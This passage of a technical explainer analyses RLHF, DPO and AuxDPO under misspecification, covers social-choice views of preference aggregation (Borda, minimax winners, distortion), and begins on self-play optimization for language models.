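If the policy and reward classes match but are both too limited, fresh samples can help. Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and restrict the reward model to the implicit rewards of the one-number policy. DPO and RLHF both stop at a θ of about 0.76, with a value of 15.6, because comparisons of responses 2 and 3 still pull θ down. In online DPO, response 2 becomes rarer as θ rises, and so do those comparisons. θ therefore rises to 2, where the value is 20.3.

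If the classes don't match, either method can produce the better policy, and a more flexible reward model can even make RLHF worse. In one construction, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, but the reward model's best available fit is 2, 2 and 0. This fits the comparisons better than any reward the policy can express, but the differences between its rewards are twice the true ones, so reinforcement learning moves the policy about twice as far as it should. Shi and colleagues say that the result depends on which method learns the better reward, and this case shows that a reward that fits the comparisons more closely is not always better.

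The researchers also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak or when both were. When both models were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers scaled up the rewards. Larger rewards make online DPO a poorer approximation of the RLHF objective.

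These results fit the theory, but the setup makes two of them likely. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward rather than one learned from comparisons. Online DPO got exact preference probabilities from the true reward in every run, even those where RLHF used a weak reward model. Shi and colleagues also replaced PPO with a simpler regression loss and used only three random seeds.

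### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO does when the policy class is too weak. Every policy has an implicit reward, so the policy class defines a set of rewards that DPO can express. With unlimited data, DPO chooses the member of this set that minimizes

$$\sum_{(a,b)} n_{a,b}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(a\succ b)\,\|\,P_r(a\succ b)\big)$$

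Here n is the number of times the dataset compares responses a and b, P\* is the true probability that people prefer a, and P_r is the probability that reward r predicts. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no probabilities measures how badly r predicts comparisons of a and b. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards the policy can express.

If the true reward is in the set, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and the counts determine which ones. Collecting more comparisons of one kind therefore changes DPO's target policy, even if every label is accurate.

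Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with the same one-number policy, starting from θ = 0. The true rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are now 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is best, and the starting policy has an expected reward of 1. Almost all the data compare responses 1 and 3.

The implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 3 by βθ, and the true difference is 1, so DPO moves θ to about 1/β, or 0.1 if β is 10. This fits the common comparison well, but the policy can't make response 1 more likely without making response 2 less likely. The probabilities of the three responses become 37%, 30% and 33%, so the policy now favors the second-best response, although no label was wrong. The expected reward falls to (e^0.1 + 2e^−0.1)/(1 + e^0.1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.97.

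RLHF with an accurate reward model moves the other way. A small increase in θ shifts θ/3 of the probability from response 2 to response 1, which changes the expected reward by θ/3 × (1 − 2) = −θ/3. The KL divergence is about θ²/3, so the objective is approximately

$$1-\frac{\theta}{3}-\frac{10\,\theta^2}{3}$$

which is highest at θ = −0.05. The expected reward rises to about 1.02.

The outcome for DPO depends entirely on which comparison dominates:

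| Training, with β = 10 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 0.97 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 1.02 |
| DPO, mostly 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 27%, 40%, 33% | 1.07 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 1.02 |

Comparing mostly responses 2 and 3 gives the highest expected reward, but it moves the policy so far that, with such a large β, the KL penalty (0.13) exceeds the gain in reward (0.07). This policy is therefore worse than the starting policy by the RLHF objective.

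Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, it reached θ = −0.43 and a reward of 1.17. The paper doesn't state β, but these numbers match β = 1.

The only problem is that one number has to account for three kinds of comparison. The starting policy gives every response a probability of one third, which rules out poor coverage. The calculation uses exact preference probabilities and the true minimum of the loss, which rules out noise and incomplete training.

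### AuxDPO

To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues let the loss explain part of the comparisons with something other than the policy. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big]=0$$

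The gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. The condition means that adding δ to the reward would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. Offsets can therefore absorb only the parts of the true reward that would not affect the policy's training, at least near the reference policy.

In the three-response example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. The true rewards then split exactly:

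$$[1,\,2,\,0]=[-0.5,\;0.5,\;0]+[1.5,\;1.5,\;0]$$

The left part is an implicit reward that the policy can express, with βθ = −0.5, and the right part is a permitted offset. With β = 10, θ is −0.05, as in RLHF. Every comparison now fits perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the result as long as the data connect all three responses.

The clearest test on language models used Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before preference training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, DPO reached 27.1%, IPO 31.7% and AuxDPO 39.3%. DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes drops in the probability of the chosen response, reached 32.6%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct answer as the chosen response, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

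Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one on MMLU-Pro and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, but IPO beat AuxDPO with Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. This measure is weaker evidence than the accuracy of written answers, since a model can rank two given responses correctly and still write a bad one.

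The experiments did not include a two-stage RLHF run, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not that it moves the policy toward the one RLHF would find. The method also follows the theory only loosely at this scale. In a model with 8 billion trainable weights, each response's gradient has 8 billion components, so the gradients of the few responses in a batch are normally linearly independent. When they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. Gopalan and colleagues therefore use a soft penalty and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Some of the benefit may come from this extra slack in the loss rather than from the correction the theory describes.

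AuxDPO is also more complicated than DPO. It needs gradients from the reference policy, and in the 8-billion-parameter runs it used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### Learning a simple reward from fewer comparisons

Even when the reward and policy classes are both adequate, a limited dataset can favor one method. Shi and colleagues argue that the reward is often simpler than the resulting policy, because people's choices may depend on only a few features of a response. A learner that looks for a reward with few relevant features then needs fewer comparisons than one that trains the policy directly.

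DPO has trouble using this simplicity because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens rather than one score for the finished response. The policy has to know at every token how promising each continuation is, and the value it needs, q\*, works backward from the end:

$$q^*(\text{token})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(\text{next})/\beta}\Big]$$

For the last token, q\* is the reward. Suppose that after a certain opening, the reference policy is equally likely to write an ending with reward 1 or an ending with reward 0. The opening's value is 0.51 if β is 10 and 0.93 if β is 0.1, because a policy with a weak penalty can learn to write the good ending. These values depend on everything the reference policy might write next, so they can be complicated even if the reward is simple.

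Shi and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about two-token responses. Each token has d features, but only k of the first token's features directly affect the reward. The second token's features include a quantity that depends on all d features of the first. A reward model receives this quantity as input because it scores the complete response, so it has to learn only k weights for the first token. DPO has to account for the quantity before the second token is generated, so its target for the first token depends on all d features.

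With n comparisons and a reward that depends on k of d features, the mean squared error in the reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for sparse reward learning and d/n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. In the worst case, no method of fitting DPO's dense target can improve on the d/n rate.

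However, the construction is very specific. The second token in every training response repeats the first, the features are linear, and the learner already knows the weights for the second token. The reference policy's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first. Shi and colleagues say their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the underlying argument to hold.

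Achieving the best rate also requires searching over all sets of k features, which is generally impractical when d is large. For a practical method that penalizes large weights, the proven error is of order √(k log d/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only once n exceeds roughly d² log d, which is about 7 million comparisons when d is 1,000. At that point, the practical method's proven error is of order 0.003, while the lower bound for DPO is of order 0.00014. The theorem therefore shows that DPO does worse than an ideal sparse learner, but it doesn't show that DPO does worse than the practical method.

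Real rewards may also be less sparse than in this example. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model needed 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, k log d would be 35% to 62% of d, so the predicted reduction in data would be less than threefold.

Their experiment supports the practical claim more directly. Starting from the same GPT-2 Large model, they trained either an ordinary reward model or a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons labeled for overall quality or safety. On smaller datasets, the ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward for both kinds of label. This suggests that explicit reward models need less data than DPO at this scale, but the experiment didn't vary how sparse the reward was, so it can't show that sparsity is the reason.

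### From three responses to large transformers

Gopalan and colleagues' theory assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference, but developers often use values around 0.1. In the three-response example, DPO fails even without this assumption. Its implicit rewards are exactly proportional to θ, so at β = 0.1 it moves θ to 10 and puts almost all the probability on response 1, for an expected reward of about 1. RLHF puts almost all the probability on response 2, for an expected reward of about 2, so the gap is much larger than at β = 10.

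The argument for AuxDPO depends on a large β. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20, as in Gopalan and colleagues' run, but the exact RLHF optimum is close to θ = −1, with a reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO corrects the direction in which θ moves, but takes it only about halfway to the optimum.

The example's single parameter is a bigger obstacle to generalizing from it. Even a transformer with billions of weights can't represent every distribution over possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect misspecification to be typical. Yang and colleagues expect the approximation error to be small in heavily overparameterized networks. Both can be right, because Yang and colleagues' condition concerns only the pairs in the dataset. A large network may fit all of those pairs and still be unable to represent π\* over every possible response. If it does fit them, fitting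 one kind of comparison doesn't require fitting another less well, so the counts of each kind should matter less than in the example.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by varying how much of each model they trained, from all the layers to only the last layer or a small set of LoRA weights within it. AuxDPO beat DPO by an especially wide margin in the most restricted settings, as one would expect if a weak policy class were the problem. The theory is therefore most relevant to developers who fine-tune only a small part of a model. AuxDPO also did better when all 8 billion weights were trainable, which could mean that misspecification persists at that size or that the offsets help in some other way.

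Treating language as a choice among a few complete responses may understate the difficulty for DPO. It leaves out the token-by-token values that a policy has to represent, which are a reason to expect the policy class to fall short before a reward class of the same size does. This is related to the generation–verification gap, the idea that judging a response can be simpler to learn than producing one.

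More capacity doesn't remove every kind of misspecification. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that even an unrestricted score can't match every pattern of pairwise preferences, because for any three responses, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores imply that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 60% of the time, no reward model of any size can fit all three preferences, and neither can any policy's implicit reward.

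## Preferences that no reward can rank, and the minimax winner

In the example at the end of the last section, majorities preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. These preferences didn't fit Bradley–Terry, but a score could still rank the three responses correctly, even if it got the percentages wrong. Some groups have preferences that no score can rank.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A third of people rank them A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

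Each person in this example has a consistent ranking. The cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, comes from combining these rankings. The 2024 paper by Swamy and colleagues that introduced SPO also cites psychological research in which a single person's choices form a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of responses is exactly tied, some score agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough.

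### Four ways to define the best response

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, defines a winner in several ways. A Condorcet winner beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. A Copeland winner wins at least as many of these votes as any other response. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against a randomly drawn alternative, so a 99% victory adds more to it than a 51% victory. The minimax winner, SPO's target, is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

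The cycle has no Condorcet winner. Each response wins one vote and loses one, so all three tie under Copeland, and each has a Borda score of 50%. To find the minimax winner, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities in the distribution. A rival that always answers C beats A two thirds of the time, beats B one third of the time and ties with itself, so its win rate is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}p_A+\tfrac{1}{3}p_B+\tfrac{1}{2}p_C=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{6}(p_A-p_B)$$

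A rival that always answers C wins more than half the time unless p_A ≤ p_B. One that always answers A does so unless p_B ≤ p_C, and one that always answers B does so unless p_C ≤ p_A. Only the equal lottery, which gives each response probability one third, meets all three conditions.

Unlike a Condorcet winner, a minimax winner always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a distribution, and a random person picks the better of two samples, one from each distribution. Each player's win rate is linear in that player's own distribution, and a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution. By the minimax theorem, there is therefore a value v such that player one can guarantee a win rate of at least v, and player two can keep player one's win rate from exceeding v, which guarantees player two at least 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so their guarantees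 must be equal and v is one half. A distribution that guarantees a win rate of at least one half is a minimax winner.

The theorem requires a policy class that contains every mixture of its members. The one-number policy from the last section doesn't have this property, and a neural network with a fixed number of weights may not either.

Liu and colleagues prove that when there is a Condorcet winner and no ties, the minimax winner is to give that response every time, even if the other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, a fourth response beats three others 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, while those three beat each other in a circle. No score can rank all four correctly, but the fourth response still has the highest Borda score, so the cycle doesn't affect which response comes first.

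### A fitted reward ranks by Borda score

Swamy and colleagues liken training a reward model to picking the Copeland winner. However, their formula adds up the margins of a response's wins and losses instead of counting its wins, so it is a Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) identified Borda as the rule behind RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

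The proof is short. At the best fit, changing any single score slightly doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, which means that for every response y

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Here z is a response drawn at random from the comparison data. The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. DPO fits the same scores, so the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy also rises with its Borda score.

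The Copeland description does fit some pipelines. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting Bradley–Terry to those labels ranks responses by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. Discarding the minority votes therefore changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine noise removal.

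The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. A real reward model computes its scores from features, and the result can be worse than Borda. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the best-fitting reward can rank a response above another that every voter prefers. This can happen when two responses have nearly the same features. Their scores are then almost equal, so ranking them in the wrong order adds little loss, and a reward that does so can still have the lowest total loss if it fits other comparisons better. Earlier work had shown this for linear rewards, and Hollender and Kraiczy extend it to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded weights.

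Reward-based RLHF and DPO can fail to find the minimax winner even when scores are unrestricted. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a cycle in which people prefer A to B 70% of the time, always prefer B to C, and always prefer C to A. The minimax winner gives A and B probabilities of 5/12 each and C a probability of 1/6. The Borda scores are 35% for A, 65% for B and 50% for C. Starting from a uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO therefore make B more likely than C and C more likely than A, whatever the KL penalty, so they never give A and B the equal probabilities of the minimax winner. With a KL weight of 0.1, they answer B about 98% of the time, and a policy that always answers A beats them in 69% of comparisons.

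### When 49% of people get their last choice

The minimax winner looks attractive when preferences form a cycle, because it spreads the disappointment among people. It is harder to defend in the following example, which has no cycle. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. The table shows what each rule does when the data compare all pairs equally often.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
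|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda score | 51% | 74.5% | 24.5% | B |
| Best-fitting Bradley–Terry score | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 | B |
| Probability under the minimax winner | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |

A narrow majority prefers A to each alternative, so the minimax winner always answers A, even though 49% of people rank it last. The fitted reward favors B, which is everyone's first or second choice. It ranks B above A because its scores predict that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do.

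In this example, the minimax winner leaves "a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy", which Swamy and colleagues say it never does. The minimax guarantee limits how often people prefer a rival's response, but only on average over everyone, so the same people can lose every time. In the three-way cycle, each person gets their first choice a third of the time and their last choice a third of the time, but that fairness comes from the cycle's symmetry. The definition of the minimax winner doesn't ensure it elsewhere.

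Their motivating example has the same problem. Half the population prefers one option and half prefers the other, but the reward model happens to score one slightly higher, so the policy ignores half the people. With an exact tie, though, every distribution over the two options is a minimax winner, including one that always gives the same answer. If one option has any majority, it is the only minimax winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to criticize both methods, because without a KL penalty they switch completely from one answer to the other as support passes 50%.

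Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, defend the majority's choice. They use a similar example in which two of five people rank three colors red, green, blue and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of the pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so a fitted reward favors red, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, the reward would have favored blue. It seems odd that green's presence should decide between red and blue when everyone prefers red to green.

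C has the same role in the 51/49 example, where a small share of it is enough to rank B above A. If C makes up a share w of the responses sampled for comparison, B's Borda score exceeds A's by 0.49w − 0.01(1 − w), which is positive once w is above 2%. The response that RLHF favors can therefore depend on how often the developer happened to sample a bad alternative. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, because sampled responses often include many paraphrases of one answer.

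One can reasonably reply that C isn't irrelevant, because comparisons with it show that 49% of people like A least. Borda favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones. Some people want that from a chatbot, and others find it bland.

Rankings alone can't settle this, since they don't measure how strongly people feel. If everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last, the average utility is 0.51 for A and 0.745 for B. With the same rankings, A's supporters could instead get 1 from A and almost nothing from B, while B's supporters get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The averages would then be 0.51 for A and about 0.05 for B.

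### Distortion: the cost of not knowing how much people care

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose because of this. They give each person i a utility u_i between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that people choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big)$$

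Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility, and is separate from the KL weight. At β = 0, everyone picks at random. At β = 4.6, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks the better response only 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1. When β is very large, people pick the better response almost every time even when the gap is small, so their choices no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

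A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method matches the best permitted policy for every population.

No method can reach 1 in general. Suppose β is 4.6 and about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one response, S, and nothing from any other. The other 81% get nothing from S and 0.1 from every other response. The minority's strong preference for S exactly offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so every comparison comes out 50–50 and the win rates don't distinguish S from the other responses. But S has an average utility of 0.187, and the others only 0.081. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly miss S and lose a factor of 2.3 in average utility.

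In the limit, examples like this one show that the distortion of any method is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which Gölz and colleagues also write as (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as β grows. They prove that NLHF achieves exactly this bound, for any reference policy and any limit on the KL divergence from it. The formula gives 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10. At β = 4.6, NLHF is therefore certain to get at least 43% of the best possible average utility, given enough data.

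The proof uses the definition of the minimax winner directly. The NLHF policy beats or ties every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, U\*. A win rate is an average of sigmoids, and straight lines bound the sigmoid from above and below between −β and β. Replacing the sigmoids with the upper bound gives

$$0\;\le\;\text{win rate}-\tfrac{1}{2}\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U_{\mathrm{NLHF}}-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,U^*$$

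and solving for U\*/U_NLHF gives the bound. A fitted reward gives no such guarantee, because it ranks responses by how they do against the responses in the dataset, which may be very different from the best alternative.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis. Without a KL constraint, it is at least (1 − o(1))β, which is roughly twice NLHF's distortion when β is large. The upper bound is the square of NLHF's distortion, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in β.

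To see how, take β = 10 and three responses. Almost everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, but 3 people in 10,000 get 1 from B and 0 from the others. C appears in the comparison data more than 20,000 times as often as A or B, while the reference policy almost never writes it. Nearly all the comparisons that involve A or B are therefore against C, and both nearly always lose. B wins 0.035% of the time, because of the few people who prefer it, and A wins 0.027%, so B gets the higher score. Since the KL constraint prevents the policy from writing C often, RLHF favors B. The average utility is then 0.0003 instead of 0.1, more than 300 times lower. NLHF compares A with B directly, and 73% of people prefer A.

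This example depends on a huge mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference policy generates. In the standard pipeline the two are much closer, because labelers compare responses from the fine-tuned model. Gölz and colleagues have only a lower bound of about β on how bad RLHF can be when the distributions match. The exponential result is a good reason to avoid comparison data from unrelated models, but we can infer little from it about ordinary RLHF.

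The proof that NLHF is the best possible method also depends on how many comparisons each person supplies. If each person supplies one, the proof covers every method. If people supply several, a method that tracks which person made each comparison might do better, and the proof covers only methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so it doesn't show which method is better for a given population. With the evenly spaced utilities above, and if people always choose the option they prefer, the 51/49 example gives RLHF an average utility of about 0.745 and NLHF 0.51. Enough noise in people's choices removes this difference. A's supporters prefer A to B by only 0.5, while B's supporters prefer B by 1, so A's supporters make more mistakes. At β = 4.6, A wins only 47% of its comparisons with B,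 and the minimax winner is B. A becomes the minimax winner only when β is above about 7.8, so NLHF's low average utility depends on labelers who choose wrongly no more than about 2% of the time when two utilities differ by 0.5.

### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are common. When they randomly drew the share of the population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. The proof covers both labelers who rank responses at random and a model in which each response has a weight and those with larger weights tend to rank higher.

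The theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems. In the model with weights, the chance that a random person ranks response i above response j is λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so a reward fits the population's preferences perfectly. Cycles appear because a majority vote among three or five labelers is a noisy sample of the population, and with enough responses, some of these votes will form a cycle by chance. When all rankings are equally likely, the population is tied on every pair, so any cycle again comes from sampling noise. Fitting a score averages out such cycles, as a developer would want.

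The 6% figure doesn't have this problem, since it concerns the preferences of whole populations, but it wasn't calculated from anyone's actual preferences. Liu and colleagues cite one study, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), that found a cycle in real data. It shows that cycles exist among people, but not how often they occur in preferences over a chatbot's answers.

AI judges, the language models that many developers now use to compare responses, also sometimes produce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports cycles in 3.3% to 8.6% of triples on three benchmarks for one of the judging methods it tests, and in 2.0% for labels that average GPT-4o's judgments on a five-point scale. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-4o was more consistent than the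 weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

These cycles come from a single judge contradicting itself, and researchers mostly treat them as errors. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that they make model rankings based on win rates against one baseline unreliable, and recommends tournaments instead. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to reduce the cycles with six prompt templates had limited success, and tries to remove them from judges' training data. If the cycles are errors, a minimax winner that randomizes because of them is adapting to the judge's mistakes.

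The better reply for defenders of the minimax winner is that their case doesn't depend on cycles. The 51/49 example and the color example have none, yet the fitted reward still ranks another response above the majority's choice. The distortion bounds don't require cycles either. The practical importance of the problem depends on how often the response with the highest Borda score differs from the one that beats all others, and the rate of cycles doesn't measure that.

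### Limits of the game, and proportional alternatives

NLHF uses the win rate itself as the payoff of its game, but a developer could use some function Ψ of it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which functions preserve the useful properties of the minimax winner. The game always selects a Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if

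$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t\ge\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12$$

This condition is mild, which helps NLHF because a learned preference model is always somewhat wrong, and its errors distort the true win rates. Even a model that gets the percentages badly wrong can still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided that it gets every majority right and rates a response as tied with itself. In a near tie like 51/49, though, a small error is enough to get the majority wrong.

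When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural requirement is that the policy should use only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. In the three-way cycle, the Smith set is all three responses. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the game meets this requirement only if it also satisfies

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$$

For a preference model, this means the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the original NLHF paper, don't guarantee this. For example, a model that favors whichever response comes first could give A a 60% chance of winning when A is first and B a 55% chance when B is first. Averaging over the two orders fixes the problem but requires a second pass through the model.

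The log-odds of the win rate, which standard RLHF uses under Bradley–Terry, also satisfy both conditions. NLHF therefore differs from RLHF in having an opponent that adapts, rather than in the payoff. IPO uses plain win rates against a fixed opponent, and if the KL penalty is removed, it picks the Borda winner, as RLHF does.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth and learnable choice of payoff can guarantee that the game has a unique equilibrium that exactly reproduces the diversity of people's preferences, even if Bradley–Terry holds. Such an equilibrium would, for instance, give one answer 70% of the time if 70% of people prefer it. The theorem concerns games without a KL penalty, so it doesn't contradict the earlier example in which RLHF and DPO matched the 70% preference among ten labelers.

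Picking a random person and giving that person's favorite response, a rule economists call random dictatorship, achieves proportionality by definition. In the 51/49 example, it gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. Kim and colleagues show that no method can implement this rule from pairwise win rates alone, because populations with different favorites can have the same win rates. If half of people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair is tied and nobody likes B best. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair is also tied, but a third of people like B best.

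But win rates do limit the possible shares. Everyone who likes B best prefers it to A, so B's share of first choices can't be more than its win rate against A. In the 51/49 example, this limits A to 51%, B to 49% and C to 0%. The shares have to add up to 100%, so they must equal these limits. Kim and colleagues use this idea to work out which shares are consistent with the win rates. They then construct a policy that gives every group's favorite at least a minimum probability relative to the group's size. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and a setting gradually moves the policy toward the Condorcet winner.

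Another way to serve a divided population is to show several answers and let the user pick. This doesn't help if the policy always writes the same one. In the 51/49 example, three samples from the minimax winner are three copies of A, and 49% of people would still rather have B. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that NLHF can gain almost nothing from extra samples. They propose a game with k + 1 players in which each tries to beat the best of the others' responses. At its equilibrium, k samples from one policy achieve a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any policy that gives one answer. That is 75% with three samples, and no method can do better in general. With one sample the guarantee is 50%, the same as NLHF's. This gain requires users who are willing to compare answers, or a second model that can predict which one they would choose.

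### Three different uses of "minimax"

Two other approaches to RLHF are also designed for a worst case and are easy to confuse with the minimax winner. They differ in what an imaginary opponent can choose.

| Method | The opponent chooses | Result in the 51/49 example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax winner | a rival policy | always A |
| MaxMin-RLHF | the group of people to satisfy | A one third of the time, B two thirds |
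| Pessimism about the reward | a reward function that fits the data | always B, given unlimited data |

The table's results for MaxMin-RLHF and pessimism leave out the KL penalty. The MaxMin-RLHF result uses utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and last choices.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts people into groups, learns a reward for each group and maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. If the policy answers A with probability p and B otherwise, the group that likes A best gets an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5p and the other group gets 1 − p. The lower of these rewards is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where each group gets 0.67. The sizes of the groups have no effect, so p would still be 1/3 if 99% of people liked A best. This protects minorities much better than the minimax winner does, but it gives a tiny group as much weight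 as everyone else. It also needs reward functions, which the minimax winner avoids, and they must be comparable across groups. Kim and colleagues note that developers often don't know which group a labeler belongs to.

Pessimistic methods address uncertainty about the reward function. A limited dataset is consistent with many reward functions, and these methods choose a policy that does well even under the least favorable of them, which makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the fitted reward. They don't address disagreement between people, because they still assume that one reward function describes everyone. As the data grow, the range of plausible rewards shrinks to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the policy moves toward B.

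## Self-play: finding the minimax winner with one model

With three responses and a table of win rates, we can find the minimax winner in a few lines of algebra. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so training has to find the winner by trial and error. The traditional method, dueling, uses two learners. Each writes a response, a judge picks the better one, and both learners adjust. If they adjust suitably, their average behavior approaches an equilibrium of the game.

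Dueling with language models requires keeping two full-size policies in memory, and training two networks against each other is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues designed SPO to avoid both problems. They prove that one policy playing against itself is enough to find the minimax winner.

### Why the second learner is redundant

Let the payoff of response y against response z be

$$s(y,z)=2P(y\succ z)-1$$

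so that a certain win pays 1, an even match pays 0 and a certain loss pays −1. The probabilities that y beats z and that z beats y add up to 1, so s(y, z) = −s(z, y). This property is called antisymmetry.

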